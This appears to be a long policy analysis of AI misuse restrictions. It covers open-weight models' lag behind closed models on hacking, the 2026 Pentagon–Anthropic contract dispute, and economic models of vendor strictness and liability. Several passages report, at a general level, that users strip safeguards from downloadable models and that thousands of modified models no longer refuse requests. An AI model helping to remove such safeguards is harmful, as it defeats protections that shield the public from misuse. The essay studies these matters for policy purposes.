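The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

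AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch's cyber index combines several benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the longer lag doesn't show that open models fell further behind after July. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported a third estimate, 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research.

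It isn't clear that open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking. When it came out in June, it was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, but its overall ability was similar to that of one from December.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
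|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | Several | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
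| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large or small difference in harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model released in July. It completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If harm were proportional to the success rate, *h* would be about 1/7 compared with the best model. But misusers could make up some of the difference by trying more often, and open models are often cheaper to run.

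More attempts help less when a model can't do the task at all. The same assessment asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best closed models gained full control over what code ran in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

Easy tests can hide such gaps. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark called CyberGym. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as they can. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on a harder benchmark. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for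 an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

### Biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. The nearest evidence is from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to bring out the most dangerous abilities of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released almost four months earlier. This gives a minimum lag for one model, and the result is more than a year old.

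A small comparison from September 2026 is more favourable to open models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes giving several models a harmless question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. An expert graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question can't establish how far open models lag, but the results show why an honest biologist might switch to one.

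The lag in biology could be longer than in other fields. Early research suggests that leaving material on biological weapons out of a model's training data makes the model less likely to give dangerous answers. If the developers of the best open-weight models did this, people who downloaded them would have to make up for the missing material as well as get past refusals.

### Models that the public can't use

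All these estimates compare open-weight models mainly with closed models that companies have released or let others test. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The lag behind the released model is four months, but the company had that ability seven months before anyone could download a model that matched it.

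The extra three months count as a benefit of restriction only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. If it spent them on ordinary testing, people who wanted to misuse the model would have had to wait anyway.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, was much further ahead of the trend in hacking than most new models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates its lead at about seven months, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. If open-weight models had stayed about six months behind the trend, they would have needed roughly a year to match Mythos.

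They may have needed only half that time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said in September that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, and a model can have similar abilities without being as reliable. Still, a company that withholds an exceptional model can't count on its lead lasting as long as the trend suggests.

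The measured lag can also be misleading when closed developers pause releases. If open developers keep releasing models, theirs will appear to catch up even if the closed developers are still improving their own in private.

### How easy it is to find an unrestricted model

AISI notes that users can permanently remove the safeguards on downloadable models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards also differ widely between hosted vendors. A misuser blocked by one company may therefore be able to use another company's newest hosted model, and the lag could then be much shorter than the estimates for open-weight models, or zero.

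Many people can use a model whose restrictions someone else has already removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that users had modified to stop refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. The increase suggests that unrestricted models have become much easier to find, which matters most for casual misusers, but it doesn't measure how many people use these models or how capable they are.

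A misuser may also get more help from a weaker model that always attempts the task than from a stronger one that usually refuses. The UK AISI and CAISI tests don't capture this difference, because they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on.

### What six months of delay are worth

Suppose again that misuse of a new ability would cause 10 units of harm a month, but that defenders can halve that harm after six months of work. Without a restriction, misuse causes 60 units of harm in the first six months and 30 in the next six, or 90 in a year.

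Suppose vendors restrict the ability for six months, until an open-weight model matches it. If nothing leaks and defenders use the time, there is no harm in the first half of the year and 30 units of harm in the second, so the restriction has prevented 60 units.

If defenders wait until the attacks start, the misusers do the full 10 units a month for the rest of the year. The total is then 60, so the restriction prevents only 30 units.

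| What happens | Harm in months 1–6 | Harm in months 7–12 | Total | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Six-month restriction, defenders use all of it | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The same, but a fifth of misuse leaks through | 12 | 30 | 42 | 48 |
| Six-month restriction, defenders do half the work in that time | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Six-month restriction, defenders wait for attacks | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
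| Three-month restriction, defenders start at once | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

In this example, each month of delay, up to six months, prevents 10 units of harm if defenders use the time and 5 if they don't. A three-month restriction therefore prevents 30 units if defenders use the time, the same as a six-month restriction if they don't.

A delay that defenders don't use can be worth even less. If the defences would eventually stop the misuse completely instead of halving it, a delay would prevent 60 units of harm if defenders used it, but only postpone that harm if they didn't.

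### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. Some defenders appear to have used this time after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Mythos Preview's results may be partly due to how much was spent on running it. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

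After finding a flaw, defenders also need enough time to write a fix and deliver it to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Once attackers have a model this good, a published fix can help them until users install it.

Critics of restriction reply that defenders can't prepare with a model they aren't allowed to use. Verified access helps those who qualify, but anyone can use an open-weight model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

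Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. That is a good reason to give hospitals a head start, but it doesn't resolve the objection about access. A hospital that can't use the restricted model has to rely on its software suppliers to find the flaws and its own staff to install the fixes.

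Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a head start by delaying the release of the weights. In August, Zhipu was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios, but it had released the model more widely by late September. If the delay gave defenders six weeks, it would prevent 15 units of harm in the example, compared with 60 for six months.

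## A large customer that refused the restrictions: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Most customers who leave an AI vendor over its rules do so privately, but the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, left Anthropic publicly in 2026. Outsiders therefore know which suppliers took over the work and roughly how long the change took. The two sides disagreed about mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Whether these uses count as misuse is disputed, since the Pentagon demanded only the right to do what the law allows. The contract moved to other suppliers, but there is no public evidence that the uses Anthropic forbade took place there.

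### What Anthropic refused to allow

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, under looser rules than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those rules permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

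In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

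The two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. A scammer would have ignored such rules, but the Pentagon spent months trying to remove them. Evidently, even unenforceable restrictions can matter a lot to a customer that expects to keep to its contracts.

### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon mainly argues that a military can't depend on a tool if the supplier can veto lawful uses of it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time when they needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts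 linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

Another democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not a technology executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping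 control over lawful military uses of a tool the military relies on.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a developer is well placed to know how its own model fails. It also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can already collect a lot of information about people, from social media posts to concealed carry permits. No person could read it all, but an AI model could combine it into profiles of millions of people. "All lawful uses" might therefore include surveillance that legislators never considered.

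Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. That weakens the argument about a veto, because a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and nobody in the court cases disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. The argument is stronger when the buyer has no alternative ready. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says the Pentagon was mistaken to rely solely on one model, regardless of who made it.

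### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the company's challenges to two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | A procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
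| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it doesn't work, whatever their motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views |
| No advance warning | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, and justified by the need for speed |
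| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Upheld the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on how the government had behaved. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

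The appeals court gave less weight to that last point, because the Pentagon will want newer models and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant the definition to cover deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

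The majority's reading could therefore affect restrictions at every vendor that sells to the Pentagon. A vendor that refuses a term would risk being treated as a security threat, which would hurt it much more than losing one contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

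### What replaced Claude, and how long it took

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements with it alongside Anthropic in July 2025 (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

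Installing the replacements took much longer than signing the deal. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude, which the military was then using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

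ChatGPT was also late to arrive on the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. It was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel (2026), *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but officials didn't announce its arrival, together with Grok's, until August 31 (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The department had missed its target of finishing by the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽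 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

The switch took about seven months, even though the Pentagon had three other large suppliers under contract and the president had ordered it to stop using Anthropic. Much of the difficulty was probably specific to the military, which has to test each new model before using it on sensitive systems. A phishing gang can try another chatbot without anyone's approval, so the Pentagon's experience is a better guide to how hard switching would be for a bank or hospital that has built one vendor's model into its software.

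It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster. But Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models, and Michael was Anthropic's main opponent in the dispute. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the portal, which can't run agents or connect to an inbox, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models either.

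The government also remained interested in Mythos, the one Anthropic model that had no obvious substitute. According to April news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. A vendor seems able to keep even a customer that has publicly declared it a danger if its model is far enough ahead of the alternatives.

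### The terms the new suppliers accepted

OpenAI's published policy is stricter about weapons than the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in its agreement with the Pentagon. It later had to amend the agreement, and Sam Altman admitted he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

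In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo. If the amended limits work, however, OpenAI's contract largely keeps one of Anthropic's two restrictions. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. That would fit Judge Lin's finding that the punishment was mainly about Anthropic's public criticism.

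Less is known about the other suppliers' terms. Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so Google's and xAI's agreements presumably allow any lawful use. Sankar said the Pentagon also uses open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Some demand also went to smaller companies. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals were suddenly calling defence AI start-ups.

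### Whether the forbidden uses moved

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If it wasn't doing either, *m* in the net-reduction formula was zero, and the ban had no such use to stop or move to another supplier.

The work that moved to other suppliers was work Anthropic had allowed, such as sorting intelligence and planning operations. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He denied that AI picks the targets. If he is right, the new models do much the same work as Claude did.

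Outsiders can't check this because the systems are classified. The two sides may also define mass surveillance differently. If analysts used AI to combine legally collected records on millions of Americans, the Pentagon could call it lawful analysis, while Anthropic might say its contract forbade it.

The restrictions could also have mattered later, as autonomous weapons improve and become more tempting to use. Suppose there were a one in five chance that the Pentagon would want a forbidden use within three years, and that any of its four main suppliers could provide it. If only Anthropic banned the use, the chance of it happening would still be one in five, though the ban might cause some delay. If all four banned it, the chance could fall close to zero, unless an open-weight model were good enough. OpenAI's amendment may therefore matter more than Anthropic's refusal did by itself.

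In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was already storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services in September but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If it did, the surveillance moved to another supplier and *s* was close to 1. Storage is also easier to replace than a leading AI model, because different companies' servers store recordings equally well.

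### How other customers and staff reacted

Hegseth had told Anthropic what he would do, so the company knew that refusing put much more than a $200 million agreement at risk. Its refusal was therefore a credible sign that it took its restrictions seriously. If other customers valued such a sign, some of them should have moved towards Anthropic.

Many consumers did, at least briefly. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Claude's app rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295% in a day.

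These are changes over one or two days, so they don't show how many people stayed with Claude. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, and the dispute gave it a lot of free publicity. Some people were probably protesting against Trump or OpenAI and might have downloaded any rival's app. The ban on surveillance also protected American customers, who may care much less about a vendor's efforts to stop phishing.

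The Pentagon's blacklisting gave businesses a reason to leave Anthropic. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted the company with what it described to the court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude in their defence work. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

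Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It had earlier told the district court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. Because Anthropic is suing over the designation, it has good reason to emphasise its losses. But even if the figures are right, they reflect customers' fear of the government more than their opinion of the restrictions.

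The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and many other civilian agencies began dropping Claude within about a week of Trump's order. They were obeying the president, so their departure is likewise no evidence that they wanted to do anything Anthropic forbade. Earlier, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, but Anthropic worked with the agency to adjust its access. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

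Staff at competing companies supported Anthropic more openly than most of its customers did. OpenAI and Google employees, acting personally, filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. These employees are a tiny share of the industry's workforce, and someone can defend Anthropic's right to speak without agreeing with its restrictions. But AI companies compete for researchers, so a vendor may listen to its staff on questions that its customers ignore. The backlash inside OpenAI was part of the pressure that led it to add the surveillance limits to its own contract.

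## Which market structures change the outcome

OpenAI's staff helped push the company towards limits that its largest government customer hadn't wanted. Most vendors also have to consider revenue. A vendor that loosens its rules gains customers whom others turn away, but it may lose some who prefer a careful supplier. Whether it gains more than it loses depends on the market.

### When a vendor loosens its rules

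Suppose honest customers spend 600 a year on AI, and *n* equally good vendors split that revenue evenly. All of them enforce use restrictions at first. If one vendor stops, risky customers bring it 100 a year, but half of its honest customers leave for stricter competitors.

With two vendors, each earns 300 from honest customers. A vendor that loosened its restrictions would lose 150 to gain 100, so both stay strict. With four vendors, each earns only 150. Loosening then costs 75 and still brings in 100, so one vendor loosens its restrictions.

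If a permissive vendor also expects to pay 40 a year in damages to victims, loosening in a four-vendor market costs 75 + 40 = 115. That is more than the 100 it brings in, so all four vendors stay strict again.

In general, let *H* be the total spending of honest customers, *d* the share of them who leave a permissive vendor, *R* the revenue from risky customers, and *L* the expected liability. A vendor loosens its rules if:

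**R > d × H ÷ n + L**

| Vendors | Honest revenue each | Honest revenue lost by loosening | Choice without liability | Choice with liability of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 150 | Strict | Strict |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | Indifferent | Strict |
| 4 | 150 | 75 | One loosens | Strict |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | One loosens | Indifferent |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | One loosens | One loosens |

When all four vendors enforce strict rules, misusers have no permissive vendor to move to, so the displaced share *s* is zero. Once one vendor loosens its rules, they can all move there, and *s* rises to 1. If that vendor's AI is just as useful to them, the net reduction in misuse falls to zero, even though the other three still enforce their rules.

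Those three have no commercial reason to complain. They pick up the permissive vendor's lost honest customers, which raises their revenue from 150 to 175 each. The permissive vendor also earns 175, of which 75 comes from honest customers. A second vendor wouldn't follow it, because it would give up half of 175 to get half of the risky revenue, or 87.5 for 50. The market therefore settles into separation, with three strict vendors and one permissive one. (With eight vendors, a second would loosen too.)

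### Which assumptions matter most

The number of vendors matters here because they divide the revenue from honest customers among themselves, while a lone permissive vendor gets all the revenue from risky ones. If a vendor that became permissive served only the risky customers it already had, it would gain 25 and lose 75 with four vendors, and gain 50 and lose 150 with two, so it would stay strict in both cases. The assumption that all risky customers move to the permissive vendor fits organised scammers, who look for a permissive supplier, better than casual misusers, who often don't.

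The example also assumes that all vendors are the same size. If one of two vendors earned 500 from honest customers and the other earned 100, the smaller one would lose only 50 by loosening its restrictions, so it would loosen them. A newcomer with no honest customers would lose nothing. The size of the smallest vendor with a good enough model therefore matters more than the number of vendors, and a market dominated by three large, careful vendors can still have a permissive supplier.

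The most doubtful assumption is that half of the honest customers leave. If only a tenth did, a vendor in a two-vendor market would lose 30 and gain 100 by loosening its restrictions, so it would loosen them. Buyers can rarely see how well a vendor enforces its policy, and misuse mostly harms other people, so the true share may be closer to a tenth than to half. The example also does not show that a monopolist would be strict, because its customers would have to give up AI altogether to punish it.

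### Whether competition makes vendors careless

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

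Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are four agencies and their services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), an agency gains twice as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does.

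Adding more agencies doesn't necessarily make the AI safer. Each agency then sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so agencies would pay for less safety on their own.

The provider may invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain with the agencies over fees and gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose extra training costs the provider 60 and saves the agencies 100. If the provider can collect only half of that saving, it won't do the training, because it would spend 60 to get 50, even though the provider and the agencies together would be 40 better off.

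Tsoy also concludes that competition among several providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. In the vendor example, by contrast, adding vendors can make one of them permissive. The results differ because accidents in Tsoy's model harm the firms that buy the AI, so those firms will pay to prevent them whoever the provider is, whereas a phishing attack harms a stranger. If accidents cost the firms nothing in Tsoy's formulas, neither they nor the provider invest anything extra in safety. Tsoy's result is therefore a reason to expect competition to improve chatbots' advice, but not to expect it to make vendors turn scammers away.

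### Honest buyers and the cost of switching

If honest buyers care more about strictness, *d* rises and loosening becomes more expensive. Without any liability, a vendor in the four-vendor market would stay strict only if more than two-thirds of its honest customers were ready to leave if it loosened. Public grades for enforcement could raise that share, but only among buyers who care about misuse.

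Voluntary restrictions work better when risky customers find it hard to switch vendors and honest customers find it easy. Less misuse then moves to permissive vendors, and honest customers can more easily punish a vendor for loosening its rules. AI may have the opposite pattern, since a scammer can try another chatbot in minutes, while a company that has built one vendor's model into its software may need months to replace it.

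Software that makes it easy to swap models would help honest customers leave a careless vendor. Many customers already switch. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many companies' models, fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, while Chinese models gained.

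The OpenRouter figures are poor evidence that use restrictions drive customers away. The US government didn't limit access to the leading models until June, and open models were already gaining ground because they were cheaper. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch between models, so its users probably move more readily than most. The figures show that a large amount of demand can change suppliers within six months, but they don't measure how much of it was misuse.

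### Open-weight releases

A good open-weight model can make vendors stricter without reducing misuse. Suppose some risky customers download one for free, and a permissive vendor would earn only 60 from the rest. In the four-vendor market, loosening would still cost 75, so all four vendors would stay strict. Someone who looked only at vendors would conclude that the restrictions had worked completely, but the misusers would keep using the downloaded model. How much harm they could do would depend on the capability lag.

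Regulation can affect how many developers publish their weights. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer would respond if a regulator set a threshold for openness and penalised developers that fell below it. In the paper's model, unregulated developers tend to keep their most capable models closed, because they can charge for them, and to open weaker ones so that other firms will adopt and improve them. The effect of a penalty or a change in the threshold on that choice depends on how good the AI model is to begin with.

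Qiu and colleagues don't model misuse, but their reasoning suggests a risk in making use restrictions compulsory. If the requirement applied only to hosted models, some developers might avoid it by publishing their models' weights, and nobody would then monitor the users.

Governments could also discourage the release of the most dangerous models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects China to want this too if people come to think that models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are a risk, according to PYMNTS. Discouraging these releases would reduce *s* more than stricter rules at any one hosted vendor, though it would also take free tools away from defenders.

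### A dominant buyer

A very large customer can push vendors to loosen their restrictions or to enforce them better. The Pentagon used its position to demand fewer restrictions, which would raise *R* in the example. A government could instead buy only from vendors that pass an independent test of their enforcement.

The government could offer a contract worth 120 a year that only strict vendors can bid for. If each of the four vendors has an equal chance of winning, each would lose an expected 30 by loosening its restrictions. Adding the 75 in lost honest revenue brings the total to 105, just enough to keep them all strict. If the government instead gave the contract to its favourite vendor, the other three would have nothing extra to lose, and one of them would loosen. The threat of exclusion also does little to deter a vendor with no chance of winning, such as a small foreign company.

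### Liability and insurance

Liability is the only cost in the example that doesn't shrink as the number of vendors grows. A 2% chance of having to pay victims 2,000 gives the expected liability of 40. But a permissive vendor with only 500 in assets couldn't pay more than that, so its expected liability would be 10. In the four-vendor market, loosening its restrictions would then cost it 85 and bring in 100. Liability therefore deters rich vendors more than poor ones, and a poor vendor may also have the fewest honest customers to lose.

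Compulsory insurance could fix this. If an insurer had to cover the full 2,000 and could tell permissive vendors from strict ones, it would charge a permissive vendor at least 40 more. If it charged both the same, a vendor would save nothing by being strict. Insurers would have as much difficulty as buyers in judging enforcement, but they have their own money at stake and can demand a vendor's records before they offer cover.

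The effect of a liability law also depends on whether it creates new liability or only divides existing liability differently. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving some existing liability from firms to the AI provider changes neither side's safety investment or profit, because the provider charges higher fees. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it. The first effect outweighs the second when safety work can prevent most accidents.

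Liability for misuse would usually be new to vendors, who rarely pay the victims of a customer's scam. Victims would have to show which company's model the scammer used and that better enforcement would have stopped the scam. Suits blaming xAI for what Grok produces are an easier case, because Grok posted many of its images publicly under its own name. Courts haven't yet decided enough cases like these to estimate *L* reliably. Developers of open-weight models would be even harder to hold responsible, since they can't see who uses their models.

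### Cloud hosts, app stores and payment processors

Permissive vendors often depend on a few other companies that could cut them off. If a payment processor did so, the vendor could lose its honest revenue as well as its risky revenue. In the four-vendor market, a permissive vendor earns 175 while its payments continue. A 15% chance of losing everything would reduce that to about 149 on average, slightly less than the 150 it could earn by staying strict, so even occasional cut-offs might be enough to make permissiveness unprofitable compared with strictness.

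Payment processors helped push Pornhub and Civitai into removing material, but many of the visitors and models turned up on other sites. Processors also have no duty to distinguish misuse from disputed uses, so they may cut off a lawful business just to avoid trouble.

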